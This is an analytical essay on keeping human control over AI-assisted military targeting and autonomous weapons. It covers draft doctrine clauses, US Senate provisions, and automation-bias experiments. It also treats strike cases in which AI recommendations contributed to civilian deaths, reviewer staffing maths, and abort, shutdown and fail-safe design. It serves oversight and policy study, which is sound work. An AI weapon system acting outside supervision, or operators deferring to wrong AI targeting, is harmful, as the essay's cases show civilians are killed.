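- Tempo: deliberate, dynamic or time-sensitive.
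- AI role: decision support, recommendation, or recommendation with execution.

This makes 45 cells, which the article deliberately leaves empty. Its purpose is to get Defence to publish the framework, so that the services can write their own instructions to fit it. A drafter might fill some of the cells like this:

| Phase | Tempo | AI role | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Time-sensitive | Decision support | Software may discard images by itself; an analyst checks a sample every shift |
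| Target development | Deliberate | Recommendation | An analyst confirms each target from a recent source outside the AI system before it joins the list |
| Engagement | Dynamic | Recommendation | A named officer approves each strike |
| Engagement | Time-sensitive | Recommendation with execution | Automatic fire against incoming weapons only, under a supervisor |
| Effects assessment | Dynamic | Recommendation | Software may propose a second strike, but an officer looks at the images before ordering it |

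The second row addresses the kind of failure Baker described. The last row is meant to keep a wrong damage assessment from leading directly to another attack.

Such a matrix would also make changes in doctrine easier to see. According to Bloomberg, the Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 lets AI start certain steps under supervision. This could be a minor change if the steps are image searches, or a very large one if they include proposing targets for attack. The department could publish which cells had moved from approval to supervision without revealing how it fights.

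Forty-five rules are too many to remember in combat, but many cells can share a rule, and a unit needs only the rules that apply to its own equipment.

### Two sample clauses

For a system that works by approval, with the human in the loop, a clause might read:

> The system must not release a weapon until the approving officer named in the strike order approves that engagement. Before approving, the officer must confirm the target's identity from at least one source outside the AI system and must review a current estimate of civilian harm. Each approval covers one target inside the ordered area and expires after ten minutes, or sooner if the track breaks or civilians enter the expected damage area. If the officer does not reply, the system must hold fire.

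The last sentence matters most when time is short. An article in The Cove describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide on a recommendation from an ally's model, including thirty for legal advice. Without a stated default, a unit could treat silence as consent. The demand for an outside source follows the article's suggestion that legal officers ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI".

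Unit procedures can specify the details. An article in The Cove describes one in which the operator reads out the AI's recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identifier and a flag showing where the data came from, and the commander acknowledges each aloud. In another, a second officer must also agree if the expected civilian harm passes a threshold or the recommendation comes from an ally. Both procedures add delay, so the article proposes that units set the maximum delay in advance.

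For a system under supervision, with the human on the loop:

> The commander named in the operation order may switch the system to automatic fire only against incoming missiles, rockets and uncrewed aircraft. The order must set the area, the maximum number of engagements and a period of no more than four hours. The system must not fire on people or on crewed vehicles, vessels or aircraft. A trained supervisor must watch it throughout and be able to halt its fire at any time. If the system reaches a limit or loses contact with the supervisor, it must cease fire until the commander reactivates it.

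Here the commander exercises most of the judgment when the system is activated. When missiles arrive within seconds, the supervisor may be unable to prevent the first wrong shot but can prevent the second. The clause therefore confines the system to targets where a mistake is less likely to kill someone. The drawback of its final sentence is that a crew under attack might want the gun to keep firing after a cable breaks. A drafter who agrees with the crew should add an exception. Building a reliable stop is an engineering problem, and deciding how many such systems one supervisor can watch requires evidence about operators' performance.

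### The Senate framework and the December 2026 bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put a standard for human control into law. Its framework formed part of the draft defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, the yearly bill that sets policy for the US military. As Liang and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describe the text, it contained these items:

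- Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".
- Design and use must allow commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.
- Human operators must be able to supervise the system, with a means of intervening or ending its action.
- Fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control.
- The system must give its controllers adequate monitoring data.
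- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- Its operation must comply with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy.
- The directive's review process becomes law, with added criteria for testing. The Pentagon's operational test office must check that systems work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt.
- The department must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
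- The department may not use AI or autonomy to decide on the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon.
- It may not apply lethal force through AI or autonomy without appropriate levels of human judgment.
- It may not use the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.

The items on intervention, monitoring data and records are the most useful, because an inspector can check whether a system has them. The record of targeting logic would also help investigators after a mistaken strike. The ban on lethal force is much weaker than it looks, because it depends on the same undefined phrase as the directive. "Ultimate human responsibility" identifies who is accountable for a strike, but it does not ensure human control, because an officer can be accountable for a strike that a weapon chose without human input.

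The Coons–Reed bill, which the committee's text largely tracks, is stricter than the directive in one respect. It requires personnel to "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI, which amounts to a human on the loop. The secretary of defense can exempt a weapon that nobody monitors continuously from the policy and its reviews after finding it safer and more reliable for its task than supervised alternatives. The secretary must notify the congressional defence committees, and the exemption fails if any of them objects within 30 days. The bill's ban on lethal force without human judgment would still apply to an exempt weapon. This is a reasonable way to handle a hard case, because it requires a comparison and gives someone outside the department a veto, but the bill does not specify how the secretary should make the comparison.

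The committee also incorporated large parts of a bill by U.S. Senator Mark Kelly, which sets requirements for any autonomous weapon or AI capability that the department develops, acquires or operates. Under his amendment, the department could no longer delete the requirement for human judgment, but it could still decide what level was appropriate. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer probably overstated the amendment's effect when they reported that it would effectively override the president's order to rewrite the directive, by blocking the removal of humans from the kill chain.

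The framework was not yet law on 8 December 2026. The committee had sent the defence bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9, with Kelly himself voting against it over its cost and other issues. The bill went onto the Senate calendar on 15 June as the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), and the House passed its own version on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that draws on both. The same day's print of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) had no bill number yet. Both chambers still had to pass the negotiated text, and the president still had to sign it.

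The committee's announcement did not list the AI provisions the negotiators kept. The research and testing part of the bill includes sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and on a repository for tests and evaluations, but neither heading shows that the negotiators kept the June framework. Anyone drafting from the framework should treat its items as proposals and check each one against the negotiated text.

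### Nuclear launch

The decision to launch a nuclear weapon is the clearest case for an absolute limit. An error could kill millions, and because a launch is a single decision, automating it would not relieve staff of thousands of routine approvals. For most other weapons, people disagree about how much risk to accept for greater speed.

A bipartisan group in Congress sought a ban in 2023, and the Senate committee's June text would have enacted one. The Coons–Reed version allows exceptions that "another statute" may provide. It also binds the secretary of defense, while the authority to order a launch belongs to the president. It would therefore stop the department from running a system that makes the launch decision, but would not prevent a president from acting on an AI's advice.

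The ban also covers only the decision itself. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 2 June that would have prohibited AI in the targeting of nuclear weapons, but Liang reported that the committee left that prohibition out. Annett and Giordano's point about late approval applies especially here, because a president with minutes to respond might be looking at a warning that software generated and a list of options that software ranked.

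In November 2024, U.S. President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was a political commitment and provided no way to verify compliance. A state could adopt a stronger rule for its own forces that bars AI systems from ordering or carrying out a nuclear launch. The rule could also require officers to try to confirm any warning from an AI system with a separate sensor, and to report whether they succeeded, before the warning reaches the head of government.

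## Giving operators enough time, staff and training

Every standard of human control relies on a person who can use their authority in the time available. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which can fail when there is too little time to react. An officer with the authority to approve strikes can still lose every part of that loop. The newest image of the target may be years old, forty more recommendations may be waiting for review, or an order to stop may arrive after the missile has hit.

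### How oversight fails

The most obvious cause is lack of time. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers fighter pilots who also supervise armed drones. If a drone's software produces a list of targets during a fight, the pilot may not notice that one of them is a civilian aircraft.

Alerts also take up operators' limited time. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026), a paper on cyber defence, concludes that oversight of AI is only as good as the human's capacity to perform it. It warns against systems that send decisions to a reviewer without accounting for fatigue.

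Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss something because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, lists reduced situational awareness and the decline of manual skills among automation's effects on operators. An analyst who has spent a year approving the software's identifications may no longer be able to tell a rocket launcher from a crane lorry without help, and so may have little basis for disagreeing with the software.

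### What the experiments found

The first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population had fairly encouraging results. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds the cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

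On the easier pictures, cadets followed the AI in switching to a wrong answer in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those trials include ones where the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimate, using a statistical model, that cadets switched 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and infer that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. That inference looks doubtful because the 45% seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with an answer that was already right. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched answers, and their totals match the number of all easy rounds with AI advice.

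The cadets took a short survey for a little course credit, with no fatigue or danger. The design also could not measure errors of omission.

People did much worse in an experiment where they could not check the advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians, for 650 milliseconds apiece. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said which it had been, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could be wrong, and its opinions were random. When it disagreed, 135 participants in the laboratory reversed 58.3% of their identifications, and 423 participants online reversed 67.3%. Accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online.

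These participants were civilians doing a memory task that, as the researchers stress, does not resemble real military target identification. The two experiments also counted errors differently, so the gap between 8% and 58% can't be taken as the effect of military training. A more likely reason for much of it is that the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while the civilians in Holbrook and colleagues' study had to rely on a fading memory. An officer who sees a label and a confidence score, but not the imagery behind them, is closer to the civilians' situation.

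Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see the AI's recommendation. This may help, but participants in their study had already committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still deferred to the robot. A reviewer also needs evidence to re-examine.

Wrong advice can do as much damage when it comes from a person as when it comes from an AI. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues, including a researcher from Britain's defence laboratory, asked 295 people to tell real faces from synthetic ones. On the 40 faces with wrong guidance, participants agreed with it an average of 17.9 times when they thought it came from an AI and 16.7 times when they thought it came from people, a difference that was not statistically significant. Unaided people get about a third of these faces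 wrong, so they would have got roughly 13 of the 40 wrong anyway. On that estimate, the guidance added four or five errors.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a moral choice. After working with a robot or human adviser for three months, 62 US cadets decided how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians in a hypothetical war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 changed their answer, in almost equal proportions for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. Still, a second reviewer who hears the first one's verdict before looking at the evidence is probably not an independent check.

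Experience only partly protects against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced readers' from 79.7% to 19.8%. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. More accurate software may therefore produce fewer errors but make reviewers less likely to catch those that remain.

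### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew. The Patriot's software classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar, and the battery received no identification signal from it. The operators had about a minute to decide, and their battery lacked its full communications links to other units that might have corrected them. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

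The operators had the authority to hold fire, but the machine indicated that a missile was coming at them, and they had little time and no independent information.

*A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human–AI Decision Making* groups the Patriot case with the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification. This was the opposite of the error in the Patriot case, so training people simply to distrust the machine would not have made the Vincennes accident less likely.

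### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli system that produced lists of suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that officers relied heavily on the system. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) summarises the best-known claim, that officers spent as little as twenty seconds checking some outputs before approving them, mainly to confirm one demographic characteristic, and did not examine how the system had classified the person.

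The Israeli army disputes this account. According to The Cove, the army acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and called the published figures "baseless in fact". Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a later Washington Post investigation, also think the reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. They believe the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

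The two accounts call for different remedies. A minimum review time would address rushed approvals, but it would do little about a commander who knowingly accepts weak identifications. A doctrine should therefore require units to record the time spent on each approval and the confidence threshold in force. An investigator with these records could have settled much of this dispute.

### Minab

The American strike on the girls' school in Minab came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System.

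The Pentagon opened an investigation into the Minab school strike in March but had not released its findings by 26 November. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that the military had delayed part of the investigation. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

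*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in a review of the strike. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision, but the review has not been published.

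Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That is compatible with much of the press account, because software can process old information as intended and still recommend a school as a target. Working as intended would not excuse a failure to warn users how old the information was, and outsiders do not know whether Maven gave such a warning.

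If the press account is right, a longer review would have helped only if it had included a fresh check, such as finding a recent image or asking an analyst who knew the town. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small".

US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. A second program could catch an outdated record if it uses different, newer data, but one that reads the same database will give reviewers another reason to trust the error.

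### How many reviewers approval needs

Suppose, for illustration, that software proposes 1,000 targets in a day, about the scale of the first day in Iran, and a doctrine requires ten minutes of human review for each.

1. 1,000 reviews of ten minutes take 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours.
2. Spread over 24 hours, that keeps about 7 reviewers busy at every moment.
3. If reviews may fill at most 70% of a shift, leaving time for breaks, handovers and hard cases, the unit needs 10 reviewers on duty.
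4. Three eight-hour shifts need 30 reviewers, before leave, sickness and days off.

At 20 seconds each, the same 1,000 reviews take under six hours, so one person could finish them in a single shift. A commander with too few staff will therefore be tempted to shorten the reviews.

The staff savings that make AI targeting attractive add to the temptation. Before the war, about 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000, according to Kahn and colleagues. The 30 reviewers in this example would outnumber the whole Maven team.

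The calculation also assumes that targets arrive evenly through the day. If half of them arrive in one four-hour rush, the unit needs about 30 reviewers on duty for those four hours. Demand is lower over a longer period: O'Connor gives 13,000 targets for the first month in Iran, or about 430 a day, which would need only 5 reviewers on duty. Planners can also review fixed targets before a war starts, as they probably did for many of the first day's strikes. But an early review goes out of date, so someone has to check shortly before the strike whether anything at the site has changed.

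Whether 30 reviewers are worth having depends on how many errors they catch. If 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers who accept 8% of wrong recommendations let 8 through, and reviewers who accept 58% let 58 through. Those rates come from laboratory tasks and will not carry over to a real headquarters, but the difference shows why a force should measure how many errors its own reviewers catch before deciding how many to hire.

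### How many drones one person can supervise

A supervisor has to respond when a system raises an alert, but does not approve each action. Alerts arrive irregularly, so some wait while the supervisor deals with others. A simple queueing model gives a rough estimate of how long they wait.

Suppose each drone raises an average of six alerts an hour, at random times and independently of the other drones. One operator handles the alerts in order of arrival and never takes a break. Handling times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 25 seconds, so many are short and a few are long. These inputs are illustrative too.

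Call the number of alerts arriving per hour λ, and the number the operator could handle per hour μ. At 25 seconds each, μ is 144. The operator is busy for a share λ/μ of the time, and the chance that an alert waits longer than t hours before the operator starts on it is:

(λ/μ) × e^(−(μ − λ)t)

With 20 drones, λ is 120, so the operator is busy 83% of the time. For a wait of one minute, t is 1/60 and the formula gives 0.83 × e^(−0.4), or about 56%.

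| Drones per operator | Operator busy | Average wait | Alerts that wait over 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 18 seconds | 10% |
| 15 | 63% | 42 seconds | 25% |
| 20 | 83% | 125 seconds | 56% |
| 24 | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, in time |

Doubling the drones from 10 to 20 makes the average wait about seven times as long. With 20 drones, more than half the alerts wait over a minute, though an operator who is busy 83% of the time may look efficient on a staffing chart. If fatigue raises the handling time from 25 seconds to 30, the operator can no longer keep up.

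Real waits could be longer, because alerts in combat are not independent. One enemy jammer may set off an alert on every drone in the same second. But software that puts urgent alerts first would shorten the wait for those alerts.

Sharing the work also shortens waits. If two operators each watch their own 10 drones, 10% of alerts wait over a minute. If they share one queue for all 20, only about 1.5% do, since one can take an alert when the other is busy. But each operator then has to know what 20 drones are doing, and an operator who has to catch up on an unfamiliar drone will take longer than 25 seconds.

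### Limits that a doctrine should set

The doctrine should set a minimum review time for each kind of target and tie it to specific checks. A reviewer can wait out a timer without looking at anything, so the software could also keep approval locked until the reviewer has opened the newest image, entered its date and named a source outside the AI system. To choose the minimum, a force can test trained reviewers on recommendations with known errors and find the point at which more time stops helping them catch more errors.

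A cap on the number of systems per operator is easy to inspect, but the right cap depends on how often the systems raise alerts. It is better to set a standard for waiting times, such as no more than 10% of alerts waiting over a minute, and calculate the cap from it. On the figures above, the cap would be 10 drones, and it would fall if a software update made the drones raise more alerts. This standard would be far too loose for weapons that can do serious harm within a minute.

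A second reviewer should look at strikes above a stated threshold of expected civilian harm and record a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's. This check on the most dangerous strikes requires only a modest increase in staff. If a fifth of the 1,000 targets cross the threshold, total review time rises to 200 hours, which takes 12 reviewers on duty and 36 over three shifts.

Training should include practice in spotting wrong AI recommendations, because a lecture on AI's limits is unlikely to be enough. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, civilians sorted images of cells with an AI that misled them on one kind of image. People without the AI got 4% of those images wrong. Among people who used it, those warned about its errors got 32% wrong, and those not warned got 35% wrong. The warning helped more in a second phase, when warned people got 15% wrong and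 unwarned people got 24% wrong.

A little knowledge of AI may even do harm. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an earlier nine-country experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, found automation bias strongest among people with limited knowledge and weaker among those who knew a lot. Operators also need accurate information about how well the force has tested each tool. The West Point cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the survey described an adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%), so an inaccurate label would probably mislead them. To keep their skills, analysts should regularly identify targets without the software, and supervisors should score the results.

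Shifts should be limited in length too. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested how well people detected undersea threats when software pointed out possible targets. Fatigue did not reduce their detection performance with the software, but it made them more confident in their false alarms. Commanders should therefore not rely on tired operators to say when they are no longer fit to judge.

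Finally, the doctrine needs a daily limit on how many targets a unit reviews. A unit can calculate its limit by multiplying the number of reviewers on duty by 1,440 minutes and by 0.7, then dividing by the minutes per review. With five reviewers and ten-minute reviews, the limit is 504 targets. If the software proposes more, the unit postpones the rest, starting with fixed targets that will still be there the next day. The software already logs how long each approval takes and how many are waiting, so it can warn the commander before the unit reaches its limit. Only a named senior officer should be able to lift the limit, in writing and for a few hours at a time.

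### Five procedures for units

The spoken call and response and the second officer's approval belong to a set of five procedures that The Cove proposes for units to try in their next exercise:

- Call and response: the commander acknowledges each part of the recommendation aloud or, when time is short, signs a checklist instead.
- Bias flag: staff tag a recommendation if its data has an unknown origin or comes from a partner, or if someone has recently updated the model. The strike can go ahead, but the unit must document it more fully and may have to review it afterwards.
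- Second pair of eyes: another officer must also approve the riskiest strikes and those that a partner recommended.
- Legal officer's script: the legal officer asks whether the target is lawful on evidence apart from the AI, whether the expected harm is proportionate, where the data came from, and whether national rules of engagement allow the strike. The last question is what the commander would ask with ten more seconds.
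- After-action review: the unit records the model, its confidence, the checks staff made and any data flags, and sends the records up for higher headquarters to compare.

The after-action review is the most valuable of the five procedures, because the other four depend on people noticing an error under pressure. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". The review records would also show whether the other four procedures catch errors.

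The legal script is harder to carry out as written. The article's scenario allows thirty seconds for legal advice, or six seconds per question, so staff would need to answer most questions before the recommendation reaches the commander. Call and response could also become a ritual in which officers acknowledge numbers they have not thought about. The Cove recognises this danger and says that an institution must ask whether the operator was still thinking clearly, as well as whether they followed the procedure.

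### The cost in speed

The main objection to all these limits is that they slow a force down against an enemy that may not accept them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools let US leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react", and a force that gives up this advantage may lose people. A rocket launcher, for example, can fire and drive away in less than ten minutes. If it gets away before it is struck, its next salvo may kill the soldiers whom the strike was supposed to protect.

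The objection is strong for fleeting targets but weak for most others. Reviewers can work in parallel, so with enough of them a ten-minute minimum delays each strike by ten minutes without reducing the number of strikes in a day. For a building, the delay rarely matters. A doctrine could require ten minutes or more for buildings and allow ninety seconds for a launcher that a second sensor has just detected firing in open country.

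The Iran campaign also suggests that a faster strike rate can be worth less than it seems. Axios's sources, cited by O'Connor, said Cooper had told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted. The war was still going on in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory.

Iran could not match American firepower, and a war against an equal opponent might leave less time for review. A doctrine can let a senior commander shorten the minimum review time in that case for a named type of target. The order should state the reason and the extra risk to civilians that the commander accepts, and it should expire within a day unless the commander renews it.

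## Designing override, termination and failover

Reviewers will miss some errors however much time they have, and equipment will break or lose contact with its operators. In an override, a person rejects, changes or stops what a system is doing. Failover is the planned switch to a backup system, a backup mode or manual operation when something fails. Both are hardest to provide in combat, because an enemy will try to cut the links and corrupt the data they depend on.

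### Refusing, aborting, deactivating and switching over

Policy texts often treat several functions as one. According to Liang's summary, the Senate committee's June framework requires "methods for intervention or termination", but the summary does not specify what an operator must be able to terminate. A switch that shuts down the control station would arguably comply, although it would not stop a munition already diving at a bus.

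A doctrine should set separate requirements for each function:

| Function | Sensing | Display | Link | Authority | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a recommendation | Evidence from outside the AI system | The recommendation, the images behind it and their dates | The unit's own network | Any reviewer | Before the strike order goes out |
| Abort an engagement under way | A live view of the target and its surroundings | Time left in which an abort will work | A working link to the weapon in flight | The operator, without asking a superior | Seconds |
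| Deactivate a system | Signs of unintended behaviour anywhere in the system | Which functions are running and which have stopped | A link to every part, or a physical switch | The supervisor to switch off; a more senior officer to switch back on | Seconds to minutes |
| Switch to a backup | Automatic detection of faults | Which system is now running, and how old its data is | A connection that does not depend on the failed part | A rule set in advance, or the shift leader | Under a second for missile defence; minutes for planning |

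Refusing a recommendation is hard if the software offers the officer nothing else to do. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose that staff should be able to reject a model's output "without breaking workflow integrity". Their paper is a design argument and reports no experiment, but the requirement is sensible. An officer who rejects a building as a target should be able to move on to the next target or plan by hand. The software should not propose the same building again unless new evidence has arrived.

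An abort has to take effect before the weapon hits. Suppose a loitering munition dives at 50 metres per second. Its video reaches the operator one second late, the operator takes three seconds to react, the abort command takes one second to arrive, and the munition needs two seconds to turn away. The munition covers 350 metres in those seven seconds, so the operator cannot abort in time in response to anything that first comes into view in the last 350 metres. The display should therefore count down to the last moment at which an abort will work.

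An operator who has the final say over each target, as with Anduril's Altius drone, may still be unable to call off the attack during the dive.

Shutting down software can leave an operator unable to abort munitions in flight if that software carries commands to them. The operator should abort or redirect the munitions, confirm that each one has responded, and only then shut the software down.

A backup system needs current data. If it starts from last night's data, it may propose a building that an officer rejected this morning, or omit a hospital that staff have since added to the no-strike list. Wei and Shu likewise want a force to be able to replace one model with another without losing its policies, records or human authority. Approvals, however, should lapse when the main system fails, because the backup may have matched an approval to a different vehicle.

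### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 directive from the Department of Defense contains several design requirements that bear on these functions:

- **Limits.** A weapon must complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area", and within other relevant constraints, consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".
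- **Tampering.** Hardware and software must have appropriate system safety, "anti-tamper mechanisms, and cybersecurity". What counts as appropriate depends on how much harm an unintended engagement or outside interference could do.
- **Controls.** The interface must provide "transparent feedback on system status" and "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions".
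- **Unintended behaviour.** For AI capabilities, the department must have "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

The directive requires only operator-supervised autonomous weapons to let operators end an engagement. Other autonomous weapons can comply without an abort link by stopping themselves at their limits.

The Department of Defense's 2023 text also has no separate rule for lost communications, although the department's 2012 text had one. Under that rule, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms were not to select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 text mentions "communications degradation" only in its definition of failure, in a list of causes that also includes jamming, spoofing and decoys.

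Much of the old rule still applies indirectly. If designers intend a drone to choose its own targets when the link drops, it has an autonomous mode, which normally requires senior review under the 2023 text. But that requirement depends on how people intend the weapon to function. The 2012 sentence specified what the weapon must not do, so designers had to work out how it would behave without a link even if nobody planned to use it that way. A state writing its own rules would do well to copy the 2012 sentence and extend it to weapons launched from crewed platforms.

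Under the directive's current text, a weapon that reaches its limits while out of contact must terminate the engagement because it cannot obtain operator input. Until it reaches those limits, the directive does not require it to stop merely because it has lost contact.

### Failing safe and failing operational

A system fails safe when a fault sends it into a state where it can do little harm. A ground robot might stop, a drone might fly home, and a munition might disarm itself. A system fails operational when it carries on, usually under narrower limits. American policy leaves room for both. According to the directive's definition of failure, reducing failure to acceptable levels "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The White House memorandum, NSPM-11, requires AI systems to be both robust and controllable, without ranking the two. Robustness,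 which it defines as maintaining a level of performance even outside intended operating conditions, favours carrying on, while controllability favours a system that people can stop.

The safe state differs from weapon to weapon, so a doctrine has to specify it for each one. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air. A munition that flies back may lead the enemy to its crew and may have no way to land. One that disarms and crashes leaves explosives on the ground, where a farmer or a child could find them. For many small munitions, the least bad choice is probably to fly to an empty area chosen in advance and detonate there, if navigation still works.

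Whether to fail safe depends on what inaction would cost. Let L be the number of lives lost on average if the system holds fire at a genuine threat, D the number lost if it fires at the wrong object, and p the probability that the object is a genuine threat. Firing costs fewer lives than holding fire when:

p × L > (1 − p) × D, which is the same as p > D / (L + D)

Suppose a missile that reaches a ship kills 20 sailors on average, and a mistaken shot kills the two crew of a friendly aircraft. The threshold for firing is then 2/22, or about 9%. For a loitering munition searching for rocket launchers, holding fire might lead to one death on average, since another weapon can often strike the launcher later, and hitting the wrong vehicle might kill ten people. The threshold is then 10/11, or about 91%. If a fault lowers the probability of a correct identification from 95% to 60%, the ship should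 still fire and the munition should not.

Although these figures are invented, the comparison shows why a missile-defence system should normally fail operational and a loitering munition should normally fail safe. It cannot justify an individual shot, because the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets.

A defensive system that keeps operating after losing communications links still needs tighter limits on when it can fire. In 2003, a Patriot battery without its full links shot down a British Tornado. A degraded mode that barred fire along the return routes of friendly aircraft might have saved the crew, but it would have exposed the battery to some risk from a real missile on the same path.

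Because a ship's missile defence should carry on, the sample clause that makes supervised systems cease fire on losing contact with the supervisor needs an exception. It might read:

> If a ship's defensive system loses contact with its supervisor during an attack, it may continue automatic fire for no more than ten minutes. It may engage only uncrewed objects flying towards the ship faster than the speed set in the operation order, and it may not engage anything inside a route reserved for friendly aircraft. The crew must be able to stop it at any time with a physical switch at the weapon.

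### A decision table for four faults

A crew has no time to weigh these drawbacks when a fault occurs, so the doctrine should specify the response in advance. The entries here are suggestions.

| Fault | How the system can detect it | Loitering munition | Ship's missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of link | No valid message for a set time, such as ten seconds | Select no new target. Finish an approved attack only if the order allows it and the track has not broken. Otherwise try to regain contact for a set time, then fly to the disposal area | Continue under narrower limits while the crew restores contact |
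| Loss of navigation | The satellite signal disappears, or disagrees with the onboard motion sensors | Break off while the estimated position, with its margin of error, is still inside the boundary. Then disarm | Continue, since the radar measures threats relative to the ship. Require approval for each shot if the location of friendly routes is in doubt |
| Sensor conflict | Two sensors give different identities or positions for one object | Break off and ask the operator. If no answer comes, do not attack | Show the crew the disagreement. Fire automatically only if every working sensor puts the object on a path to the ship |
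| Suspected intrusion | Commands that fail authentication, altered files, or actions that nobody ordered | Accept no new target and no wider area. Abort any attack, then disarm | Disconnect from outside networks. The crew takes local control and reloads the software from a trusted copy |

A jammer can block satellite navigation and the control link together, so the table should also include a rule for combined faults. The munition should follow the strictest row that applies. A person should also have to approve any return to normal operation after these faults, because a munition that resumes its attack as soon as the signal returns may be acting on an order that its commander has since withdrawn.

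Engineers can build these rules into the software. The directive's glossary includes a "state transition matrix", which records how a system can move from one operating state to another. The matrix for a munition that follows the table would contain no path from "link lost" to "select a new target".

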